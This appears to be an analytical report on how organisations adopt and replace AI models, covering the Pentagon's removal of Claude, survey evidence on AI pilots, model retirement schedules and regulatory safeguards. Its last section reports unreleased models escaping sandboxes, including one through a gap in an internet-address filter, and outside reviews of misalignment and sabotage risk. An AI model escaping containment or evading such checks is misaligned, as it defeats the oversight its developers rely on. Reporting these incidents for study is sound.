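Engineers can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Other work falls between the two. Palantir and other contractors had built Claude into their own products, so they had to reconnect data feeds and adjust what they send to the model. Each new model also needed security approval and testing to confirm that it behaved as expected on military tasks. Nobody has published how much money or how many staff hours the replacement required, so elapsed time is the only available measure.

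Politics makes even the time the move took hard to interpret. The president's deadline gave it a priority that an ordinary upgrade wouldn't get, but staff who expected the ban to be lifted had a reason to go slowly. The department also wasn't moving to a better product. In February an official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that rivals "are just behind" in specialized government uses. The next day, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), an official predicted that disentangling Claude would be very painful and said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". An ordinary buyer could have avoided that pain by keeping the old model until a replacement was ready.

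The migration provides little evidence about whether the memorandum's modular designs work. Contractors had connected Claude to their systems before Hegseth's order, so the six months mostly reflect how hard it is to replace a model in systems that nobody had required to be modular.

The memorandum may also have made the break more likely. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Easier replacement gives a buyer more suppliers to choose from, but the buyer loses one by setting a condition that a leading supplier won't accept. Michael called it a mistake to rely on one model, because any supplier can fall behind the frontier. That lesson holds whoever was right about the contract. A second approved supplier protects a buyer against falling behind, as well as against a dispute, a price rise or a withdrawn model.

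Other organizations can't use the Pentagon's times to estimate their own, because most don't run secret networks or need the National Security Agency's approval, and most couldn't attract eight AI companies to replace one. It's also unclear whether the memorandum made a difference, since ChatGPT might have reached GenAI.mil in August without it. Two late upgrades are too few to show whether the department is getting faster.

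### Whether slowness is the greater risk

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not behaving quite as intended). He argued that military AI is a race. That argument is somewhat persuasive for targeting or cyberdefense, but much less so for GenAI.mil, whose users fill out travel forms, draft contracts and summarize documents. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use OpenAI's models for combat. If a better drafting tool arrives a month late, the department loses some staff time.

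Kane and Chaudhry support removing unnecessary barriers but think the 30-day rule could defeat its own purpose, because users will learn to distrust a model and work around it if testers have too little time to find out how it fails. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so it is poor evidence about the models the department is installing now.

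Kane and Chaudhry's point about capacity is stronger. The department went from one supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Suppose each supplier releases a new model every two months and each model takes 30 days to test. Testers would be busy half the time with one supplier, but with eight they would have about four models to test at once. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline and called for reliable and controllable AI, but it didn't assign an office to do the checking or provide money for it. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its flagship projects and has not explained their status.

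The dispute remains partly hypothetical because the department has yet to meet the 30-day limit for any GenAI.mil model with a known release date. But a delay doesn't necessarily mean that a model has been well tested. Security approval establishes that sensitive data should stay inside the system, not that the model summarizes a contract correctly or ranks targets sensibly, so the department could take months to approve a model and still know little about its errors.

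Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department doesn't have enough computing capacity and needs models of the right size for each task. This is another reason not to install every new model everywhere, because a rule based on release dates doesn't account for computing capacity or model size.

A single time limit for every use is hard to defend. Thirty days may be enough to replace a drafting tool whose users read what it produces. For targeting, the department should keep using the old model until the new one passes tests on military tasks, however long that takes. The six-month phase-out of Claude gave the Pentagon this kind of overlap, which it could have used to run both models on the same cases and compare their errors.

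## What company surveys and accounts show about AI projects and assets

The Pentagon is an unusual buyer, and its switch away from Claude is a single case. Surveys cover thousands of ordinary organizations, but two results that people often cite as proof that AI projects fail are weaker evidence than they seem. One is that only 25% of pilots reach production, and the other is that 95% earn nothing.

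### What Deloitte's 25% counts

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It asked them to estimate what percentage of their organization's AI experiments had gone into production, and 25% answered 40% or more. That 25% is a share of leaders, but the headline of The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presents it as a share of pilots. The article's text describes the finding roughly correctly.

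If every leader's organization counts equally, the average share of pilots that reached production could be from 10% to nearly 55%. It would be 10% if the top quarter had deployed 40% of their pilots and the others none, and nearly 55% if the top quarter had deployed all of theirs and the others just under 40%.

The question also counts pilots that are still running as not deployed. Suppose a company starts ten pilots at the beginning of every quarter, each takes nine months, and half of them go into production. After a year, it has started 40 pilots, finished 20 and put ten into production. Its leader would correctly answer 25%, although half of the finished pilots succeeded. A company that begins starting pilots more often will look worse on this measure for a while, even if its success rate stays the same.

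Every organization in the sample already used AI daily, and every respondent had a role in its AI work, so the survey doesn't show how an organization new to AI would do. Respondents were also optimistic, with 54% expecting to have at least 40% of their experiments in production within three to six months. This is only a forecast by the people in charge of the projects, though Deloitte, which sells advice on this problem, presents it as evidence of a clear path.

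Deloitte also notes that a project estimated at three months can take 18 months once it has to connect to existing systems. Pilots usually run on cleaned data with a small team, while a live system needs security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance. Deloitte doesn't report how often projects overrun by this much, but 18 months is close to the Home Office's two years.

### Where the 95% comes from

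The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops technology for networks of AI agents. The group interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada (2025), whose Fortune article helped make the figure famous, described the sample as 150 interviews.

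According to the report's summary, 95% of organizations are getting no return. In its more detailed results, which cover AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organizations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organizations that had not run a pilot. One in four of those that ran a pilot put a tool into production. Many more organizations, about 40%, reported deploying a general-purpose chatbot.

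The report's definition of success is also unclear. In one place, it counts a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere, it refers to measurable effects on profit and loss, assessed six months after the pilot. Estrada wrote that about 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", which is a much harder test. The Home Office's summarization tool would probably fail both financial tests, because saving 23 minutes a case brings the department no extra revenue and may not reduce its budget.

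The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organizations, it means two or three of them. Even if the 52 had been chosen at random, which they were not, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. The MIT group described its figures as directionally accurate, because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

Deloitte's respondents were much more positive, and 66% said AI was already improving efficiency and productivity. But only 40% said it was reducing costs and 20% that it was increasing revenue. Many organizations apparently save time without cutting costs or earning more, which may explain why most leaders are satisfied even though few pilots affect the accounts. A planner who wants a pilot to show a financial return has to decide beforehand how the organization will use the time saved.

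### What official statistics can add

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on about 1.2 million businesses, including many with no interest in AI. For two years, it asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The share reached about 10% by the fall of 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%, so the new wording raised it about as much as the previous two years of adoption had.

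The most common reason firms gave Bonney's team for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. For most of them, a failed pilot was not the reason.

The survey is much better than Deloitte's or MIT's for measuring how many firms use AI, but it doesn't count pilots. A company that tried a tool in March and dropped it in April answers no in May, as does a company that never tried one. The Bureau returns to the same businesses every 12 weeks, so it could find those that switch from yes to no and ask them why. That would give planners a more reliable abandonment rate than any they have now.

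### When stopping a pilot is a success

Even an accurate abandonment rate wouldn't show how well firms run their pilots. Suppose a pilot costs £120,000 and a successful rollout is worth £1 million. Four pilots cost £480,000, so a company that deploys one in four comes out ahead, and it would break even at about one in eight. A company that deploys nine out of ten may be choosing only projects it was already sure of, and so spending money on pilots it learns little from.

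Tewari points out that deployment status alone can't show whether a stopped pilot was a failure or a real option that the company was right to let lapse. It also can't show whether a firm with many disconnected pilots is unable to commit or is building useful ability. He calls for records that follow individual projects over time, including their aims, design, each change of stage and eventual results. He suggests public procurement inventories, software repositories and repeated surveys as partial sources.

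The most useful record would be the stopping conditions the company wrote down before the pilot began. If the pilot met one of them and ended on time and within budget, the company used its option to stop as intended. If it ran for another year and ended when its sponsor left, the company probably let it continue without deciding whether to stop it. A researcher would also need to know what the company kept from the pilot. A team that dropped a tool in 2024 might use the same test cases to choose a better one in 2026, but a survey would still count the first pilot as abandoned.

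Pilots that continued need the same scrutiny, because a company that never stops a project has no abandoned ones to report but may be paying for several that are useless. Deloitte describes a related habit: organizations keep starting new pilots because they are cheap, instead of doing the harder work of expanding successful ones. One healthcare AI leader told Deloitte that people running pilots often had no answer when asked how they would scale up.

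### Why firms say they stop

S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 managers and technical staff in North America and Europe for a 2025 report. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier, and that the average organization dropped 46% of its proofs of concept. The main obstacles were cost, data privacy and security. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

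For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, asked 65 data scientists and engineers why AI projects fail. Four of the leading causes were a misunderstanding of the problem, inadequate data, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI. The fifth, and the only one involving new technology, was that teams cared more about using the latest technology than about helping users.

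Being overtaken by a newer model is not among the main reasons for abandonment in any of these studies. That suggests it is a less common cause than poor data or a vague purpose, but the evidence is weak. Survey respondents usually choose from a list, so they can't report a cause it leaves out. They may also describe the same event differently. If a company drops a tool because a newer one does the job for a tenth of the price, its manager could reasonably give cost as the reason.

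AI projects do sometimes become obsolete. The British government, for example, retired its Redbox assistant after similar tools came with Microsoft software it had already bought. But Redbox had worked for its users until then, whereas a pilot with no clear purpose would fail with any model. An organization should therefore sort out its data access and goals before it worries about obsolescence.

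### Whether exposed firms invested less

Company accounts can help show whether firms treat AI as a reason to wait. If they do, those with the most at stake should have held back on investment when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues tested this in *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026). According to Tewari's summary of the study, firms with a larger share of work that generative AI could do reduced their investment after the launch. The researchers attribute the fall to the option to wait, since managers didn't know what AI would cost, how well it would work or what rivals would do with it.

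A companion study supports part of the waiting explanation by showing that uncertainty rose at the exposed firms, as that explanation requires. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same event and US corporate bond data from 2021 to 2024 to compare how borrowing costs changed at more and less exposed firms, a method called *difference-in-differences*. The gap between a firm's bond yield and the yield on government debt widened by nearly 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) for each standard deviation of exposure. Options traders also priced in larger swings in the exposed firms' shares, and analysts disagreed more about their earnings.

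Another possible explanation, given the bond result, is that exposed firms invested less because borrowing became more expensive. The increase looks too small to explain lower investment at an average firm, since eight basis points on a £10 million loan adds £8,000 a year in interest, which would stop few worthwhile projects. But Gandhi and colleagues found larger increases at financially weak firms, some of which may have had to cut back.

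Timing is a bigger problem. Many exposed firms are software and technology companies, which expanded quickly during the pandemic and were already cutting back in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising steeply. A difference-in-differences design removes the effect of shocks that hit all firms equally, but not of those that hit technology companies harder. The bond researchers repeated their test with a false launch date a year earlier and found almost no effect. That makes an older trend in borrowing costs unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one in investment.

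Accounting could also make investment appear to fall. Firms record a server they buy as an investment, but a rented model or a chatbot subscription as a running cost. If exposed firms moved from owning equipment to renting AI, their measured investment would fall even if they were spending more on technology. In Deloitte's survey, 84% of organizations said they were increasing their AI investment, but many may have meant subscriptions and staff.

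In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured US firms' exposure to AI by how closely each firm's share price moved with the amount of AI that customers used on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure had about 9% higher growth in capital spending.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. A law firm whose staff draft documents all day is highly exposed in Gandhi's sense, regardless of its share price. A company that makes cooling equipment for data centers may have few tasks that AI can do, but its shares probably rise when AI use grows, and it invests because its customers are building. The periods also differ, since much of Borri's data comes from 2025 and 2026. Firms that waited in 2023 may have resumed investing once they knew more, as real options theory would predict,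 but testing this would require data on the same firms in both periods.

Firms more exposed to AI agents in particular showed no clear change in investment, but their job postings grew more slowly. Borri and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in this exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in postings over six months, with the decline concentrated in junior positions. Hiring is also a commitment, so some firms may be delaying it until they know what agents can do. Others may already be using agents to do the work, and data on job postings can't distinguish between these explanations.

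### Early and late adopters

Few studies compare the results of firms that adopted AI early with those of firms that waited. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, and finds that AI lowered productivity and profits at first and brought gains later. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time if they survived. That condition matters because the comparison leaves out firms that went bankrupt after a bad AI project.

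*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) tracked when firms installed AI products and, for each wave of adopters, compared the change in patenting after installation with the change at firms that had not adopted. Adopters went on to file more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. This suggests that firms lose some benefits by waiting to adopt, but it doesn't show that the first wave did better than the second. Firms with good ideas may also be more likely both to install AI and to file patents.

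Both studies mostly concern AI systems unlike the models that firms rent today. A factory that adopted AI in 2016 usually trained a system on its own data to predict faults or inspect parts, and no supplier could switch that system off at short notice. The size of an early adopter's advantage may not carry over to rented models, but the lesson about early losses probably does, so an agency shouldn't judge a new system by its first few months.

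### How long a model stays on sale

Suppliers publish the dates when they release models, announce their retirement and shut them down. The table lists selected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Model | Released | Shut down | Time on sale | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | January 2024 | 13 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4-32k | March 2023 | June 2025 | 27 months | 12 months |
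| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | At least 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | 11 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | 16 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | At least 60 days |
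| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months | 12 months |

The median time from a model's release to its retirement is 12 months. Buyers get less than the full period because they rarely choose a model on the day it comes out. If a buyer picks a model with a 12-month life three months after its release and launches six months later, the model has three months left. A preview like GPT-4.5 is a poor choice for any lasting system.

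Notice periods for retiring models vary more than the models' lifetimes. Google's cloud service listed a retirement date for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it released the model, giving customers a year's notice. Anthropic gave six months for Claude 3 Opus but only 11 weeks for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet. How long a model is supported also depends on the choice of cloud, since Microsoft is supporting GPT-4o a year longer for US government customers than for commercial ones.

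An organization can avoid these deadlines by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Verint has this option because it chose Qwen3-32B. The organization then needs its own servers or a company willing to host the model, and it will still fall behind the most capable models if it never replaces the one it has.

### How long the servers last

Large cloud companies spread the cost of a server over its *useful life*, the number of years they expect to use it. If a company buys $6 billion of servers and assumes six years, it charges $1 billion a year against profit. If it assumes three, it charges $2 billion. The cash it paid is the same either way. The four largest buyers disclosed these changes in company filings up to 2025:

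| Company | Earlier life | Latest change | Effect the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years, from July 2022 | About $3.7 billion more operating profit in the first year |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years, from January 2023 | $3.9 billion less depreciation in 2023 |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years, from January 2025 | About $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years for some equipment, from January 2025 | About $0.7 billion less operating profit in 2025 |

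Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers in the same month that Amazon shortened its own estimate. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and also retired some equipment early. These estimates cover servers in general, and neither company gives a separate figure for machines with AI chips.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last only two to three years, and that the largest companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said it had re-let a batch of chips with a three-year-old design at about 95% of the original price. All three had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares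 and both companies depend on customers believing that chips keep their value.

A chip can work for six years and still earn most of its money early. Epoch AI puts the rise in chip performance per dollar at 2.2-fold every two years. If rents for old chips fall just fast enough to match the value new ones offer, a chip earns about a third less each year. After three years of a six-year life, it has only 23% of its earnings left to come, while the accounts still value it at half its cost. This rough estimate supports Burry's concern about the pattern of depreciation, but not his claim about how long chips last. CoreWeave's 95% figure suggests that rents can fall more slowly, because customers will pay nearly the original price for an old chip when chips are scarce.

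### Which mismatch costs a buyer most

The table compares these lifetimes with common contract lengths and project lead times.

| Item | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Notice before a model is shut down | 2 to 12 months |
| Time a model stays on sale | 12 to 27 months |
| Lead time of an office AI project | 3 months to 2 years |
| Discounted cloud commitment | 1 or 3 years |
| British government cloud contract (G-Cloud) | Up to 3 years, plus 1 optional year |
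| US federal service contract | Often 1 year, plus up to 4 optional years |
| Server life in the accounts | 5 to 6 years |
| AI chip life according to Burry | 2 to 3 years |

The largest gap, between a model that lasts 12 months and a server that lasts six years, mostly affects the cloud company. It can run a new model on the same server, and it bears the loss if the server loses value early. An ordinary customer is affected only if the supplier raises prices or fails. A hospital that buys its own £500,000 server bears the loss itself, and would have to write off £250,000 if the server lasted three years instead of six.

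A three-year contract doesn't have to cause trouble either. Cloud discounts usually commit the customer to an amount of spending or computing, not to a named model, so the customer can change models during the contract. The danger is in fixing the price while market prices fall. Suppose an agency agrees to pay £60,000 a year for three years for a set volume and quality of work. If the market price falls steadily, by a factor of five each year, the agency pays £180,000 for work that would have cost about £37,000 at market prices, a loss of about £143,000.

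For many agencies, the costliest mismatch is between the notice a supplier gives and the time needed to approve a replacement. On the Pentagon's platform, a new version from an existing supplier took about eight weeks, while a first product from a new supplier took 29 weeks. If an agency's tool saves £1 million a year and its supplier gives 60 days' notice, the eight-week replacement would arrive with four days to spare. The 29-week replacement would leave the agency without the tool for 143 days and lose about £390,000 of savings. With six months' notice, the agency would lose about £55,000.

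Few agencies are as slow as the Pentagon, and some could use another model in the meantime. An agency that fixes its price for three years on more than about £165,000 of model use a year would lose more from falling prices than from the 143-day gap, so it should negotiate a lower price before longer notice. An agency that uses less should negotiate longer notice first, or pay to keep a second supplier's model approved and tested.

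## Keeping safeguards in step with changing models

Introducing a safeguard late can cause permanent harm, while introducing a new AI model late costs an agency some savings, which it can calculate afterward. If a tool leaves a death threat out of an asylum interview summary and nobody notices, the government may refuse the claim and send the applicant back to danger. Fixing the tool later won't undo the harm, which falls mostly on an applicant who had no say in the timetable.

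### When to delay a step that can't be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that the benefits of developing wild land should exceed the costs by some margin before a government takes a step it can't undo. McDonald and Siegel later reached the same conclusion about their Everglades canal. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a government that doesn't mind risk, as long as it may learn more by waiting.

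The same reasoning applies to an agency that checks every AI draft and could save £1 million a year by stopping. It thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden fault, which would do £8 million of harm to applicants in a year before anyone noticed and restored the checks. Over two years, stopping the checks now would save £1.8 million on average and cause £1.6 million of expected harm, a net gain of £0.2 million. If a year of tests on closed cases would reveal any fault, the agency could test first, avoid the harm and save £0.8 million on average in the second year, which is £0.6 million better than stopping now.

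If the agency could fully repair the harm for £2 million, it should stop checking now, because the expected harm would be only £0.4 million. It would also stop now if it counted only the compensation it had to pay, say £1 million. The delay is worthwhile only if the tests are good. If they would miss the fault half the time, testing first would be worth £0.1 million, less than stopping now.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

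*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applied this idea to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that there won't be one.

A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly damage it would suffer in a disaster, as a multiple of its output with the new technology, is below

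L = 1 + (ρ − g)·[(1 − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − h)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, g and h are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and e^q is the ratio of new quality to old. The chance that the technology is harmful is μ, the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike is λ, and the chance that a sector can't switch back is η.

Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4%, h at 2%, λ at 5% and η at one half. They started with a 20% chance of harm and assumed damages of one to five times a sector's output. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted:

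| Year | Remaining chance of harm | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster technology leads slightly at first because it soon becomes more useful than the old one. It should then spread much more slowly, reaching every sector after almost 60 years rather than just over 40.

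Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster does more harm if it goes wrong. Also, when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

The 60-year figure is only illustrative. The result also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, there is a case for trying it early in a few sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, so a good safeguard can save time overall.

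They also found that firms adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors where little can go wrong adopt freely while the rest wait until a set date. Similarly, an agency could use a new model for internal notes a year before using it for decisions about people.

### Whether regulators should wait too

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, reverses the options argument. He thinks the best response to fast-changing technology is often to wait, because regulators keep the right to act later, when they know more. He argues that AI would still be regulated in the meantime through consumer protection law, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents. He also fears that badly written state laws could hurt companies more than uncertainty does.

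This argument is good for harms that people can see and repair. If a shopping assistant recommends the wrong kettle, a regulator loses little by waiting for complaints. The argument is weaker for harms that can't be undone, because some of the regulator's options are gone by the time it has learned enough. Rinehart replies that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if there is still time to act.

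A regulator or agency can also keep some safeguards in place while delaying others. For example, it can keep a person checking every asylum summary but wait for results from live use before writing a detailed accuracy standard. The check is easy to drop later, but a standard written for today's models might be hard to change.

### Rules with fixed dates

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set start dates for its safeguards on high-risk uses of AI. These uses include screening job applicants and assessing asylum claims, and the act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products that already needed safety approval.

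The technical standards explaining how companies could comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU moved the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The frontier gains about 19 points on Epoch AI's index in 16 months, the length of the delay to the first date.

A fixed date gives planners something to budget for, and the duties themselves are general enough to fit later models. But a company that prepared for August 2026 paid early for something its rivals could put off, and it may take the next deadline less seriously. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the act mostly exempts systems that are in use before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. (Public authorities have to bring older systems into line eventually.)

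An organization can reduce this problem by identifying the duties it would take on anyway. For example, an agency will need logs of what its tool produced for each applicant to handle appeals, even if the EU's timetable changes.

### Protection that depends on capability

A safeguard can also take effect when a model passes a test rather than on a date. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If a model gained a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets of protections "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

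Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes, which makes it possible to see what happened as models approached the thresholds.

| Date | What Anthropic changed or decided |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after one round finished three days late |
| March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for AI research in two |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must stop; put ASL-3 into effect the same month |
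| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause, and began publishing risk reports and safety goals |
| April to July 2026 | Issued four more versions, one of them revising the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| November 2026 | Determined that it had met its AI research threshold |

Anthropic issued four versions in the first 29 months and five more in the next five months. It still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

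Anthropic mostly kept its nearest-term commitment. It built and has maintained filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy also influenced other companies, and 11 have since adopted similar frameworks.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the more distant commitments. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In the new version, some of the protections planned for more capable models, including security against theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. One executive justified the change by saying that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

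Anthropic (2026) gave a further reason when it announced the rewrite. It had found a "zone of ambiguity" near the thresholds, where tests could no longer show that a model was safe but didn't show that it was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. A long laboratory trial might have resolved the uncertainty, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Any organization has this problem if it takes longer to evaluate a model than the supplier takes to replace it.

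Anthropic's AI research threshold is an example. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level but said this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, AI that doubles the pace of progress, and no longer promised a detailed case. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which include some of what the detailed case would have covered.

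By November, Anthropic was close to the new threshold too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a stock-market filing, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But a rule that depends on a company's expectations is hard for outsiders to enforce.

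Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favorably than they had at first. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, and the policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also admit that the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

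An organization writing its own thresholds should therefore specify the next step in detail and treat anything beyond it as provisional. It should also decide what to do if a test is inconclusive, because tests near a threshold may usually be. Anthropic applied the stronger protection in those cases, which is sensible if an organization can afford it.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices in advance. Normally, a company that significantly modifies a medical device has to apply again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed companies to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their first application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new application.

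In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The device has to keep its original purpose.

A hypothetical device flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung so that a doctor looks at them first. Its maker wants to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The approved plan allows this if the new version passes a test on 500 confirmed cases that the developers never used for training. To pass, the new version must find at least 88% of collapsed lungs, with 95% confidence, and at least 85% on each type of X-ray machine.

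- The first update finds 465 of the 500, or 93%, with a margin of error from about 90% to 95%. It does well on every type of machine, so the maker installs it.
- The second finds 470, but only 39 of the 50 taken on portable machines, or 78%. The maker can't install it, although it is better on average.
- The third would also detect broken ribs. That is a new purpose, so the maker has to apply to the FDA again however well the update performs.

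The maker could retrain the second version and retest it, but if it repeats the test often enough on the same 500 images, a version will eventually pass by luck. The maker therefore needs new test images from time to time.

This design handles speed better than the other two because the regulator does its slow work once, before there is any pressure to release a particular update. The company also can't loosen the test on its own. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning in use, which don't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified at the first one.

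There is less evidence on how well these plans work, because makers keep test results in their own records and outsiders can't easily tell how often a plan has stopped a bad update. The plans are also better suited to companies that control their own models. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model can't describe a successor that its supplier hasn't built yet, but it could agree with its safety board on test cases and pass marks, and let any model that meets them take over the same task.

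### How far safeguards have fallen behind

In 2026 OpenAI twice interrupted the development of its most capable models because its safeguards weren't good enough. The first interruption, in August, followed a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it also interrupted development because it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

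On 20 September, another research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap it had found in the filter on internet addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. A week into the pause, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of this kind.

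OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and each model needs a review before staff or customers can use it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI also concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It now monitors most uses.

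The second pause lasted only 11 days, so stopping was manageable. But OpenAI made these changes after models had escaped, and its August measures did not prevent the September incident. The old containment was presumably adequate for weaker models.

In August, Anthropic published a report concluding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher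 risk.

The argument that a model is safe because it is weak no longer holds once the model improves. An organization deploying the model may be relying on this argument without having written it down. For example, if an agency lets a tool read its case files because the tool can only summarize them, the agency needs to review that access when the next version can also send email.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. A second, better-informed review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic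 announced the crossing about four months late.

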